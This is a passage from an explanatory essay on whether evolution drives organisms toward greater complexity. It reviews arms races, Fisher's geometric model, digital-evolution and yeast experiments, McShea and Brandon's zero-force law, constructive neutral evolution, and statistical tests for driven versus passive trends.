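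This is a good explanation of why the number of niches grows, but a new niche need not favour complexity. An elephant's gut is a niche, and bacteria and worms live in it. Some of the most drastic gene losses happened in bacteria that moved into the cells of more complex organisms. Waddington's process would therefore widen the range of complexity in both directions unless most new niches favoured more complex inhabitants, which the argument doesn't establish.

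### Claws, shells and eyes

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that enemies are the main drivers of evolution. Crabs crush snails, so snails with stronger shells survive more often. Crabs with stronger claws then get more food, and shells that were once strong enough no longer give adequate protection. Vermeij called this escalation and traced it in fossil shells. From the Jurassic period onwards, predators that could break or drill shells became more varied, and snails with protective features, such as narrow or toothed openings, became more common. Escalation doesn't require each side to respond equally to the other. A crab's claws may evolve mainly through fights with other crabs and defence against its own predators, even though stronger claws also make it more dangerous to snails.

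Escalation can improve adaptation without raising complexity in McShea's sense, because a thicker shell is better armour but not a new kind of part. In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of Gould's *Full House*, Richard Dawkins argued that Gould had attacked a definition of progress that already favoured human beings. He proposed defining progress instead as a lineage's tendency to improve its fit to its own way of life by accumulating features that work together. The eye is the standard example. A lens, a retina and focusing muscles can't all appear at once by luck, so a lineage with good eyes must have passed through a long series of improvements.

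Arms races matter to Dawkins because they keep selection pushing in the same direction. A species may evolve a thick coat as the climate cools and lose it when the climate warms. But predators don't lose their speed while their prey keep getting faster, because slower predators would starve. The race ends when the drawbacks of further improvement outweigh its benefits or when one side dies out, and Dawkins did not expect any single race to continue through the whole history of life.

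By this definition, evolution almost certainly makes progress, because selection produces cumulative adaptation. A rise in complexity is much less certain, because a lineage can improve its fit by losing parts and, as Miconi has pointed out, simple opponents often win arms races. Dawkins was also describing single lineages over limited periods, while Gould was describing all of life over billions of years, so both could be right.

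### The price of having many traits

Complexity may also make an organism slower to adapt. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, gave the reasoning in 1930, and H. Allen Orr developed it in 2000. *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes on Orr's paper, gives the derivation.

Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, such as leg length or blood pressure. Another point represents the best combination of traits for the current environment. A mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point. With only one trait, half of all small mutations do this. With a hundred traits, a random move is almost entirely sideways, which takes the organism farther from the best point, just as walking at right angles to the direction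 of a tower takes you farther from the tower.

If *d* is the distance to the best point, *r* the size of the mutation and *n* the number of traits, then for ten or more traits the chance that the mutation helps is approximately

1 − Φ(*x*), where *x* = *r*√*n* / 2*d*

and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For a mutation one-fifth as large as the distance to the target, the chance is about 38% with 10 traits, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. Very small mutations help almost half the time however many traits there are. But a mutation with a tiny benefit usually disappears by accident while only a few individuals carry it, so a complex organism can't avoid the problem by relying on small changes.

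Orr added this risk of accidental loss to Fisher's model and found that complexity slowed adaptation much more. When the number of traits rises from 10 to 100, the same mutation is 2.4 times less likely to help. Helpful mutations also bring a smaller average benefit, which makes them 4.2 times less likely to spread through the population, and those that do spread move it 3.9 times less far towards the target. Multiplied together, these effects make adaptation about 39 times slower. Orr called this the cost of complexity.

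Fisher's model predicts that complex lineages will be slower to adapt when conditions change, and enemies in an arms race change conditions all the time. This doesn't mean that selection acts against complex organisms, because a new part that helps its owner today will still spread, even if it makes the owner's descendants slower to adapt later. Fisher's traits are also not the same as kinds of parts, since one organ can have many traits that vary independently.

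Later models complicate that prediction. Complex organisms take smaller steps toward a fixed target, but *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* reports that they take larger ones when the target moves, because helpful mutations are rarer in them and a population waits longer for one. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* considers conflicts in which one trait has two different optima, depending on whose interests count. The conflict also disturbs traits that are not in conflict, and the total distance from the optimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits. By that reckoning, conflict would make complex organisms worse adapted, contrary to the view that it perfects them.

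### Does every mutation change everything?

Orr's calculation assumes that every mutation affects every trait, but measured pleiotropy, the effect of one mutation on several traits, is usually far more limited. Zhang (2023) reviews the evidence in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*. In one study of mice, researchers found 120 regions of the genome that influenced at least one of 70 skeletal traits, and the median region influenced six. In a survey of 558 human traits, the median gene with any detectable effect influenced five. Genes and traits also form modules, meaning that a gene tends to influence a group of related traits but not others. Selection can therefore alter the jaw, for example, without disturbing the kidney.

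These counts are probably too low, because small effects go undetected. Modules also don't eliminate the cost of complexity. Welch and Waxman (2003) modified Fisher's model in several ways in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, including letting each mutation affect only some traits, and found that the cost shrank only to a limited extent. Zhang's explanation for the remaining cost is that if a mutation affects about the same proportion of traits in every species, it still affects more traits in a complex one.

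A stronger reply is that mutations affecting more traits have larger total effects. Orr assumed that the total effect is the same however many traits a mutation affects, so that a mutation with many effects changes each trait only slightly. But researchers found that the total effect grew roughly as the number of affected traits raised to the power 0.60 in yeast and 0.72 in the small plant *Arabidopsis*. Above a power of 0.5, mutations that affect more traits also change each one more. These mutations help less often, but those that do help bring larger benefits and are less likely to disappear by chance. Adaptation is then fastest through mutations that affect an intermediate number of traits, and Zhang concludes that complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr thought and may even speed it up.

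In *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, Yıldırım and James (2026) estimated how fast helpful mutations had accumulated in the genes of mice, fruit flies and yeast. The rate was lower in the mouse and the fly than in yeast, as Orr's argument predicts. Within each genome, they grouped genes by how strongly selection resists changes to them, which tends to be greater in genes that influence many traits. With 10 or 15 groups, adaptation was fastest at intermediate levels in all three species, but with four groups the pattern was inconsistent. These results give some support to both Orr's argument and the reply to it. But the comparison between species is weak evidence that complexity slows adaptation, because it covers only three species, which also differ in population size and way of life. Fisher's model also suggests that the share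 of mutations that were helpful should fall from yeast to mouse, and it did not.

The benefits of complexity can also outweigh its disadvantages. In the simulated networks of *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, populations had to evolve high complexity to reach high fitness. Whether the benefits outweigh the disadvantages depends on what an organism has to do. Nobody knows all the pressures on a lineage in the wild, but experimenters can set the pressure themselves and observe the results.

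### A hard function built from easy ones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) did this with computer programs that copy themselves, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. Their software, Avida, held a population of 3,600 such programs, each a string of instructions drawn from 26 types. Copying errors supplied mutations, and the programs competed for the processing time they needed to copy themselves.

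A program could speed itself up by performing logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. NAND was the only logic operation among the 26 instructions, and a program needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU. The reward doubled with each NAND operation a function required, so the easiest functions doubled a program's speed and EQU multiplied it by 32. The original program had 50 instructions and could copy itself, but it could not perform any of the nine functions.

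EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In 19 of those, a single mutation completed it, but that mutation built on dozens of earlier ones. Lenski and colleagues examined one of the first successful programs by disabling its 60 instructions one at a time. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The programs had evolved much of what EQU required while selection was rewarding those simpler functions.

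The experimenters then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% under the full set of rewards, so no particular simpler function was essential. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though the reward was large.

The drawback of mutations that affect many traits appeared here as well. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 destroyed at least one function that the parent program could perform. Twenty of the 23 would have been harmful on balance if EQU had brought no reward. In three populations, EQU also depended on the mutation just before the one that completed it, and that earlier mutation had been harmful when it occurred. In one of these populations, it had cut fitness by more than half.

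In *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) doubt that such rescues are common in nature, because Avida's mutation rate, 0.0025 per instruction copied, is very high. A second mutation can therefore arrive before selection removes the first, which would be unlikely in most real organisms. They also stress that EQU evolved only because the experimenters had provided useful steps leading up to it. Avida also gave each program basic processing time in proportion to its length, so longer programs did not bear the full disadvantage of taking longer to copy themselves. The experiment is strong evidence that selection can build complex functions gradually. It can't show how often natural environments reward them, because Lenski and colleagues chose in advance to reward harder functions more.

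### Turning selection off

Random mutation away from a simple start would raise a population's complexity even without selection, so a rise under selection doesn't show that selection caused it. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2008) separated the two effects in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, using Polyworld, a simulated world whose agents see their surroundings and can move, eat, mate and fight. A neural network controls each agent, and the agent's genes determine the network's layout.

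The experiment had ten pairs of runs. In the first run of each pair, agents lived or died according to their behaviour, and the program recorded every birth and death. In the second run, a random agent died whenever one had died in the first, and two random agents produced offspring whenever two had mated. Both runs therefore had the same population size and comparable amounts of mutation, but in the second an agent's behaviour had no effect on whether it survived or reproduced.

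The complexity measure came from information theory and described the networks' activity, not how many kinds of parts they had. It is high when neurons share information but don't all do the same thing. For roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than without it, but then it levelled off. The runs without selection caught up at about step 7,000 and stayed ahead from about step 8,000, with average levels of 0.33 against 0.275 under selection.

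Yaeger and colleagues explain this as a change in what selection favoured. The first agents were too simple to sustain their numbers, so better networks spread quickly. Yaeger found that during this period the agents learned to distribute themselves efficiently between two patches of food. Once they could feed and mate well enough, most further changes were harmful, and selection held complexity roughly steady. In three of the ten runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because agents had found a better way to live.

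In a separate test, the experimenters bred agents for complexity alone. Their measured complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times its level under natural selection, but many agents spun in small circles and ignored their food. High complexity by this measure therefore does not guarantee useful behaviour.

The early rise is less impressive because the agents started with nearly minimal networks, so they had little room to become simpler and would have died out without improvement. The plateau is more informative because selection stopped the rise in complexity even though Yaeger had removed the energy penalty for extra neurons. The higher complexity in the random runs depended partly on how Polyworld encodes genes, and those runs also levelled off once mutation had thoroughly scrambled the genomes.

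Yaeger and colleagues call evolution in Polyworld entirely driven, but they mean that selection always acts on complexity, whether to raise it, lower it or keep it the same. McShea calls a trend driven only if most lineages in a clade are biased in one direction, and each Polyworld run followed something close to a single species. Yaeger and colleagues recognise this difference of scale. In their view, Dawkins may be right that selection drives change within a species over short periods, and Gould that these changes look directionless when added up across the tree of life.

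### Bodies on ice

Polyworld had one landscape, so it couldn't show whether harder surroundings favour more complex organisms, as Waddington's argument suggests. Auerbach and Bongard (2014) varied the landscape in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*. They evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulation and selected those that travelled farthest. One terrain was flat and offered a good grip. The other 49 had rows of slippery blocks, one terrain for each combination of seven heights and seven spacings, and a creature could move forward only by reaching into the gaps. They ran evolution 100 times on each of these 49 terrains, with 100 matching runs on flat ground, for a total of 9,800 runs.

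Auerbach and Bongard measured a body's complexity by how varied the curvature of its surface was, so a body with many irregular bumps and limbs scored higher than a smooth one. Complexity rose along with the distance travelled. Bodies became even more complex when the program chose parents at random, but random choice replaces individuals faster, so those bodies had been through more rounds of mutation. When Auerbach and Bongard matched the number of reproductions, complexity rose much more slowly under random choice than under selection. They made this comparison for flat ground and for one representative icy terrain.

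So selection favoured more complex bodies on both flat ground and ice, with no consistent difference between them. In a second experiment, which selected for simple bodies as well as for distance, many icy terrains produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground did. But terrains with tall blocks and wide gaps produced simpler bodies than flat ground. Creatures there fell into the gaps and got stuck whatever their shape, so selection for distance had little effect and selection for simplicity dominated.

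This is probably the most useful of the computer experiments for the biological question, because real organs take energy to grow and maintain. It supports a qualified version of Waddington's idea, that a harder environment favours complexity if a more complex body can solve the problem that environment poses. But the result covers only one task and one kind of complexity. In related work, Auerbach and Bongard found that mechanical complexity, a different measure, fell in the same environments that favoured more complex shapes.

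### Yeast that stays together

Experiments on living cells can test this without anyone designing the genetics. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported selecting single-celled yeast for sinking quickly. Once a day they let each tube stand, then started the next culture with the yeast that had reached the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations had evolved branching "snowflake" clusters, in which new cells stay attached to their parents. Researchers later traced this new level of nesting to mutations that disable *ACE2*, a gene that helps cells separate.

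Ratcliff's group kept such experiments going for much longer, and in 2023 Ozan Bozdag and colleagues described populations after 600 daily rounds of selection, or about 3,000 generations. All five populations that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, around 20,000 times their original size, with long cells and entangled branches. The populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic under the same selection for size. Oxygen reaches only the outer cells of a cluster, so a larger cluster has more cells without oxygen and grows more slowly.

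In 2025, Kai Tong and colleagues found that the yeast in ten populations had gone from two sets of chromosomes to four within the first 50 days and kept the extra sets for the next 950. Yeast with four sets usually loses the extra ones in the laboratory, but here selection preserved them because they produced larger, longer cells and therefore larger clusters.

A yeast snowflake is one level higher than a cell in McShea's hierarchy, but nearly all its cells are of the same kind. Ratcliff and colleagues saw more cells die in the larger clusters, which helped the clusters break into offspring, and they interpreted this as an early division of labour. The snowflake is still far from a body with organs. The selection was also artificial, since the experimenters removed the yeast that sank slowly every day. But predators can have a similar effect. Matthew Herron and colleagues exposed five populations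 of a single-celled alga to a predator that eats small cells, and reported in 2019 that two of them had evolved multicellular forms within about 750 generations.

Selection can also reverse the change. In 2019, María Rebolleda-Gómez and Michael Travisano reported that when they selected strongly against clusters in snowflake yeast, every line rapidly returned to single cells. Yeast can gain or lose a level of organisation, depending on which part of the tube the experimenter keeps. For selection to drive complexity upward across a whole clade, most lineages would have to spend most of their history in conditions that favour more parts, and no experiment on a single population can show that they do.

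## The case that complexity rises without selection

Complexity could rise in most lineages even if having more parts were rarely an advantage. Parts that start out alike may diverge as different chance changes accumulate in each. Organisms may also come to depend on a part they once did without, and then be unable to lose it. The added complexity does not have to be useful in either case.

### Accidents to a fence

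In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and Brandon describe a new picket fence with identical pickets. Pollen stains one picket, an animal chips the paint on another, and mould rots the foot of a third. The pickets become steadily more different, although nothing is acting to make them differ. McShea and Brandon argue that the same happens to the repeated parts of organisms, such as the segments of a worm, through accidental mutations that offspring inherit.

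Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon's zero-force evolutionary law says that in any system with variation and heredity, complexity will increase on average if no selection, other force or constraint acts on it. Complexity here includes how much an organism's parts differ as well as how many kinds there are. The law applies separately at each scale, from molecules to organs. McShea and Brandon acknowledge that Herbert Spencer had much the same idea, but they give it the role that inertia has in physics. Just as an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, they argue, an organism's parts keep diverging unless something prevents it.

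Two legs that start out the same length show how this works. In each unit of time, each leg's length changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², independently of the other leg. After time *t*, each length has variance σ²*t*. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the legs has variance 2σ²*t*. Its average is zero, because either leg may be the longer one, but complexity depends only on the size of the difference. For a normal distribution, the expected size is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which gives

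expected difference = √(2/π) × σ√(2*t*) = 2σ√(*t*/π).

If σ is 0.1 millimetres and the unit of time is 1,000 generations, the legs will differ by about 0.11 millimetres after 1,000 generations and 1.1 millimetres after 100,000.

The drunkard's average distance from the wall grows with the square root of time in the same way. Two legs can't be less different than identical, so zero difference acts as a wall too. Once the legs differ a lot, the next change is about as likely to make them more similar as more different. The trend therefore looks passive when there are only two parts.

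In an organism with many parts, complexity tends to keep rising even after the parts have diverged. Suppose an organism has 100 parts that start out identical, and we measure complexity as the variance among their lengths. If each part's length changes independently at random at each step, with variance σ², then each step adds σ² to the variance among the parts on average, however large it already is. The chance that the next step raises the variance is about 69% after 100 steps and about 52% after 10,000, so the bias becomes slight once the parts have diverged a long way. But increases remain more common than decreases in every lineage, simple or complex, which is why the trend counts as driven even though no selection acts.

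*A Quantitative Formulation of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) uses random walks to calculate how likely complexity is to increase without selection or constraint, and by how much. Biologists can subtract this expected increase from the increase observed in a real lineage and attribute the difference to selection and constraint.

### Why organisms are not more complex

McShea and Brandon don't expect real organisms to diverge at this rate, because selection often favours parts that match. An animal with legs of different lengths may walk badly and have fewer offspring. In their analogy, someone keeps repairing and repainting the fence, so the pickets stay alike even though the accidents continue.

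Even weak selection can limit how different the legs become. If selection removes 1% of each leg's deviation from the best length in every unit of time, the variance of the difference levels off at about 100σ². Without selection, the variance would reach that level after 50 units and keep growing. McShea and Brandon conclude that the real puzzle is why organisms are not more complex than they are.

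In their general version of the law, the tendency is always present, but selection or constraint may strengthen, cancel or reverse it. A lineage can therefore become simpler without providing evidence against the law, and an increase in complexity is little evidence for it. To test the law, biologists have to observe what happens when selection is weak, or estimate the effect of selection separately.

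The law also covers some changes that selection causes. If selection favours one shape for a crab's left claw and another for its right, the claws become different. McShea and Brandon count this as an instance of the law as long as selection isn't favouring the difference itself. This makes the law broader, but harder to distinguish from Bonner's division of labour, where selection also suits different parts to different tasks.

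### Do parts change independently?

The calculation for two legs assumes they change independently. But an animal's legs share their genes and much of their development, so a mutation that lengthens one usually lengthens the other. If *ρ* is the correlation between the changes in the two legs, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − *ρ*)σ²*t*. With a correlation of 0.99, the expected difference is a tenth as large as with independent legs, and with a perfect correlation the legs never diverge.

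McShea and Brandon treat links between repeated parts as constraints and leave them out of their law, just as the law of inertia leaves out friction. That is legitimate, but every organism with repeated parts has some of these links, so we can't predict from the law alone how fast its parts will diverge.

Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, object that independent change doesn't always increase differences. They imagine two populations with average heights of 3 feet 1 inch and 6 feet 11 inches. Selection then pushes each population towards its own best height, drawn at random from between 3 and 7 feet. Two such heights are on average 1 foot 4 inches apart, so the populations will almost certainly become more alike. Whether populations diverge therefore depends on how different they were at the start, but McShea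 and Brandon say that the law holds for all starting conditions.

Barrett and colleagues also consider a population in which half the copies of a gene are one version and half are another. Without mutation or selection, chance will eventually eliminate one version, so variation falls. McShea and Brandon reply that the absence of mutation is a constraint on diversity. But they also classify mutation as a force, so by their definitions no population could be free of both forces and constraints. Barrett and colleagues instead propose as the default that a population without selection, mutation, migration or chance effects will stay the same.

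Brandon and McShea (2012), in *Four solutions for four puzzles*, replied that their critics had misunderstood several crucial points. The objections do seem to defeat the claim that the law holds for every trait in every evolving system, but they are weaker against its use for repeated body parts, which often begin as near copies and so have little room to become more alike. Barrett and colleagues themselves accept that populations with the same average height will diverge if selection pushes each towards its own randomly chosen height. They also accept that populations whose heights change purely by chance, with no upper limit, will tend to diverge whatever their starting heights.

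### Nine hundred mutant flies

Researchers can observe mutations under weaker selection in laboratory fruit flies. They have given their stocks steady food and warmth for more than a century, so flies that would soon die in the wild survive in the lab (Quanta Magazine, *The Surprising Origins of Life's Complexity*, 2013). Fleming and McShea (2013), in *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, examined the descriptions of 1,955 mutants in a standard catalogue and compared 916 of them with normal flies. They left out mutants whose descriptions were vague, whose mutations didn't affect the adult body, or whose deformities they had already counted.

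A normal fly's two wings are alike and count as one kind of part. If a mutation crumples one wing, the fly has two kinds of wing and its complexity has risen. If both wings change in the same way, the fly still has one kind of wing and its complexity stays the same. Fleming and McShea also recorded whether parts had gained or lost colours and whether they had become less rounded, which counted as a gain in the complexity of shape. They did this for large parts, such as legs and wings, and for smaller ones, such as bristles and leg segments.

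| What changed | Scale | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of part | Large parts | 144 | 24 |
| Kinds of part | Smaller parts | 119 | 55 |
| Shape | Large parts | 485 | 39 |
| Shape | Smaller parts | 32 | 3 |
| Colour | Large parts | 85 | 6 |
| Colour | Smaller parts | 6 | 20 |

Gains were significantly more common than losses in every comparison except the colour of smaller parts, where the reverse was true. A normal fly's wings are transparent, so they can only gain colours, which explains some of the colour results.

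The excess of new kinds of part came almost entirely from mutations whose effects vary from part to part. In "forked" flies, for example, the bristles bend and split in different ways. The 323 mutants with variable effects had 168 gains and 30 losses. The 447 mutants with uniform effects had 48 gains and 38 losses, not a significant difference. Fleming and McShea interpret this as support for the law, since weaker constraints should allow more divergence. But a mutation that deforms each bristle differently creates new kinds of bristle almost by definition, so the comparison supports the law less than it appears to.

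The catalogue also omits flies that died before anyone could describe them. A mutation that disrupts an early stage of development may eliminate many parts at once and kill the embryo. If mutations that remove parts are fatal more often than those that add them, the catalogue will overstate the share of gains. Fleming and McShea discuss this problem and assume there is no such bias, because they found no compelling evidence either way. Their study therefore shows that mutations in surviving flies add kinds of part more often than they remove them, but not that mutations in general do.

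Most of these gains are deformities, which may not count as complexity. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biology's First Law* points out that the law doesn't directly explain how an organ like the eye arises. A crumpled wing would add no complexity on the measure that Veit and colleagues prefer.

Fleming and McShea reply that useful complexity may begin with failures of symmetry. Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw that they use to compete for mates, and some owls have uneven ears that help them judge the height a sound comes from. On this account, differences arise by accident and selection preserves the rare ones that help. That is plausible, but selection would still be most of the explanation for organs.

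### Complex shapes are easy to spoil

Complexity could keep growing at the same pace if mutations raised it as readily in complex organisms as in simple ones. *On the evolution and development of morphological complexity* (Hagolani, Zimm and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, using EmbryoMaker, a computer model of how animals develop. The team connected genes at random into a huge number of networks that controlled how cells divide, stick together, signal and die. Each simulated embryo began as a small flat sheet of cells and grew into the shape its network produced.

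Hagolani and colleagues measured complexity by how hard it is to predict a cell's position from the positions of its neighbours. A flat sheet or a sphere scores low, and a shape like crumpled paper scores high. Few networks produced complex shapes, and those that did needed fine tuning. Mutations in them tended to make the shapes simpler, because a random change to a finely tuned network usually disrupts it. The researchers conclude that where complexity does evolve, it should rise more and more slowly. Their result suggests that any upward bias in mutation would weaken as organisms became more complex, and might reverse, though they take no position on whether life as a whole has a trend toward complexity.

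The simulations also give a reason to doubt Fleming and McShea's assumption about embryos that die. If most mutations in a complex animal simplify its body, the excess of gains among living flies may partly reflect which embryos survived. Similarly, researchers who experimentally alter tooth development find it easier to make a tooth simpler than to make it more complex. But Hagolani and colleagues measured the shape of the whole embryo, not its kinds of parts, so parts could still diverge while the overall shape became simpler. Evolved networks may also tolerate mutations better than random ones.

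Real organisms don't fill the range of possible shapes. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the outlines of 944 specimens, from bacteria to plants and animals, with 15,389 artificial shapes. The organisms occupied about 0.04% of the range the artificial shapes covered. Most were threadlike, rounded or densely structured. Highly uneven forms, such as a small dense body with long, sparse appendages, were almost absent.

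Dera and colleagues attribute this to limits from physics, metabolism and development. Their result fits McShea and Brandon's view that something holds complexity back, but it can't show that complexity has a constant tendency to rise. The percentage also depends on which artificial shapes the researchers drew, and flat outlines omit internal parts.

### How a useless part becomes necessary

In 1999, Arlin Stoltzfus described another way for complexity to grow without giving the organism an advantage. Biologists now call it constructive neutral evolution. Suppose protein A works well alone, and protein B happens to stick to it without helping or harming it. Later, a mutation arises that would make A unstable without B. Because B stabilizes A, the mutation does no harm and can spread by chance. The organism now needs two proteins for a task that one used to perform, and it performs the task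 no better than before.

Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* that, in Stoltzfus's account of such a partnership, the extra part, B, is present before it is needed. The usual explanation, by contrast, would be that B spread because it improved A.

Michael Gray and colleagues developed the idea in 2010, and biologists often compare the process to a ratchet because dependencies are easier to add than to remove. An organism can safely lose B only after another mutation reverses the one that made A depend on it, whereas many different mutations could create further dependencies. If 20 possible mutations would add a dependency and one would remove a dependency, and all are harmless and equally frequent, the next change is 20 times as likely to add one as to remove one. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025),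 which extends the idea from molecules to behaviour, adds that organisms generally tolerate extra components better than missing ones.

Once A depends on B, selection eliminates individuals that lose B, although it doesn't favour the new arrangement over the old one. Fleming and McShea consider the word "neutral" somewhat misleading because selection has this role.

### Rebuilding an ancient pump

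The best-known test of the idea concerns a molecular pump that makes compartments inside cells acidic by moving protons (hydrogen ions) across a membrane. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins. In animals, the ring has one copy of Vma16, and the rest are copies of Vma3. Fungi have a third protein in the ring, Vma11, and their pumps fail without it. *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, 2012) investigates how fungi came to need three proteins where other organisms use two.

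They compared 139 related proteins from living species and worked out that Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene, which duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, around 800 million years ago. They then inferred the most likely sequences of the ancestral proteins, made genes encoding them and put those genes into yeast that lacked parts of its ring. Yeast without a working ring can't grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride, so growth showed whether the ancestral proteins worked.

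The protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. Its two descendants, the early Vma3 and the early Vma11, could each replace only their modern counterpart, and yeast that lacked both modern Vma3 and Vma11 needed both descendants to grow fully.

Finnigan and colleagues attached the ancient proteins to one side or the other of Vma16 to find out what each copy had lost. The original protein worked on both sides. After the duplication, the early Vma3 worked only on the clockwise side and the early Vma11 only on the anticlockwise side. A complete ring needs a protein on each side of Vma16, so fungi needed both copies once both losses had happened.

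Very small changes were enough to start this. Finnigan and colleagues put single mutations from the two lines of descent into the original protein. With one mutation, it could no longer do the job of Vma3, and another greatly reduced its ability to do the job of Vma11. The ring thus gained a new kind of part because two copies of a protein each lost an ability, without either needing a new function. Later imaging showed that the ring holds more copies of Vma3 than Finnigan and colleagues thought, according to *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020), but this doesn't affect the argument.

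The experiment shows that fungi could have reached the three-protein ring without any benefit, but not that they did. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialised copies may have improved fitness. An advantage too small to notice in a laboratory dish can still matter over millions of generations. Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, agrees that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage, but thinks neutrality is the most reasonable assumption until someone finds one.

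*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* later identified at least eight independent duplications of the same gene in which the copies seem to have diverged as they did in fungi. We would expect such repetition if a few common mutations are enough, but also if the specialised copies had an advantage, so it doesn't settle whether selection was involved.

Thornton's group, which led the work on the pump, later found another way that proteins can become stuck together. Where two proteins touch, water can't reach their surfaces, so mutations that make those surfaces repel water do no harm. If the proteins then separated, the exposed surfaces would make them unstable or cause them to clump. Selection therefore keeps the proteins together even if being together never had a benefit. In the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020),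 Thornton accepts that complexity is sometimes adaptive, as in the eye, but says that simple mechanisms like this one also build complexity at the molecular level.

It is much less clear that such ratchets raise the complexity of whole organisms. They make it hard to lose one protein from a system, but they can't stop an organism from losing a whole system it no longer needs, as bacteria often do when they move into a host's cells. Weak selection doesn't necessarily favour growth either, since the genomes of these bacteria shrink as deletions outnumber insertions. When selection is weak, the direction of change depends largely on which mutations are common and which can be undone, and this may differ between lineages. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, leaves open how common the process is, and it would have to outweigh loss in most lineages to produce a driven trend.

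## How a driven trend is told from a passive one

Selection, accidental divergence and molecular ratchets could each push most lineages towards more parts. To find out whether anything has done so, biologists have to look at how complexity changed in real clades. Daniel McShea proposed three tests in 1994 for telling a driven trend from a passive one, and other researchers have added methods that compare statistical models. All of these methods test for a bias in the direction of change, but they need different data and are prone to different errors.

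McShea worked out the logic on simulated clades, where the programmer decides in advance whether there is a bias. Each clade begins as a single lineage. At every time step, a lineage may gain or lose complexity, split in two or die out, each with a fixed probability. In a passive clade, the program cancels any change that would cross a lower bound. Maximum complexity rises with or without a bias, so the tests have to use other features.

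### The simplest member

One test tracks the complexity of the clade's simplest member over time, since a strong bias toward complexity in every lineage should raise that minimum. The test requires a good record of simple species but no family tree.

A stable minimum is weak evidence against a drive, because a weakly driven clade can keep its minimum for a long time. Suppose 1,000 independent lineages start at the minimum and, once above it, gain a part 55% of the time and lose one 45% of the time. After 300 steps their mean is about 35 parts, but about two of them are at the minimum, so the minimum hasn't changed.

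Yaeger, who ran the Polyworld experiments, gives a biological reason for the same problem. Simple ways of life remain available however complex other organisms become, and as long as some organisms still live that way, the minimum complexity will not rise.

A rising minimum is better evidence, if the number of species isn't falling. Suppose 1,000 lineages have wandered without bias for 10,000 steps, and about eight are at the wall. If a catastrophe then kills all but ten at random, probably none of the survivors will be at the wall, and the simplest will be about 12 parts above it on average. The minimum will have risen even though no lineage tended to gain parts.

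Gaps in the fossil record can also make the minimum complexity seem to rise, if simple species are missing from the later rocks. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) lists several sources of such gaps: soft bodies leave fewer fossils, erosion destroys some groups, and collectors favor large bones.

### Ancestors and descendants

Gregory considers comparing ancestors with their descendants the most powerful test. A biologist chooses ancestors whose complexity was well above the lower bound, then counts how many descendants are more complex and how many are less complex. Only a driven trend should produce clearly more increases than decreases. Ancestors near the bound are unsuitable because their descendants will mostly be more complex whether the trend is driven or passive.

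True ancestor-descendant pairs are hard to find, because palaeontologists can rarely tell from fossils which species gave rise to which. Instead, they often compare earlier and later species of the same genus. They may also use a family tree to pair an older species, which probably resembles the common ancestor, with a younger one that has changed more.

Some researchers infer what ancestors were like from living species alone, but this is especially unreliable when there is a trend. If the living species in a clade average 20 kinds of parts, their ancestor could have had 20, with no bias since, or 10, with a bias that added 10 in every lineage. The living species would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires fossils or other outside evidence.

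Because measurements contain errors, biologists who select ancestors because they appear complex will tend to pick species whose complexity they have overestimated. The descendants will then seem to have lost parts even if the number of parts hasn't changed.

The lower bound can also move. Gregory describes the possibility that lineages can't reverse certain changes, so that each lineage has a "moving wall" behind it. The ratchets of constructive neutral evolution would have this effect if they were common enough. Increases would then outnumber decreases even far above the original bound, and the test would indicate a driven trend, which is correct by McShea's definition.

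### Why twenty pairs are too few

Suppose a palaeontologist finds 20 suitable pairs and the descendant is more complex in 14 of them. Without a bias, each pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is about 0.12. That is too high to count as evidence of a bias by the usual standard of 0.05. If the descendant were more complex in 15 of the 20 pairs, the chance would be about 0.04, which meets the standard.

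A result of 14 out of 20 isn't evidence that there is no bias, either, because it is compatible with a true rate of increase anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 60%, a sample of 20 pairs would reach the threshold of 15 only about one time in eight.

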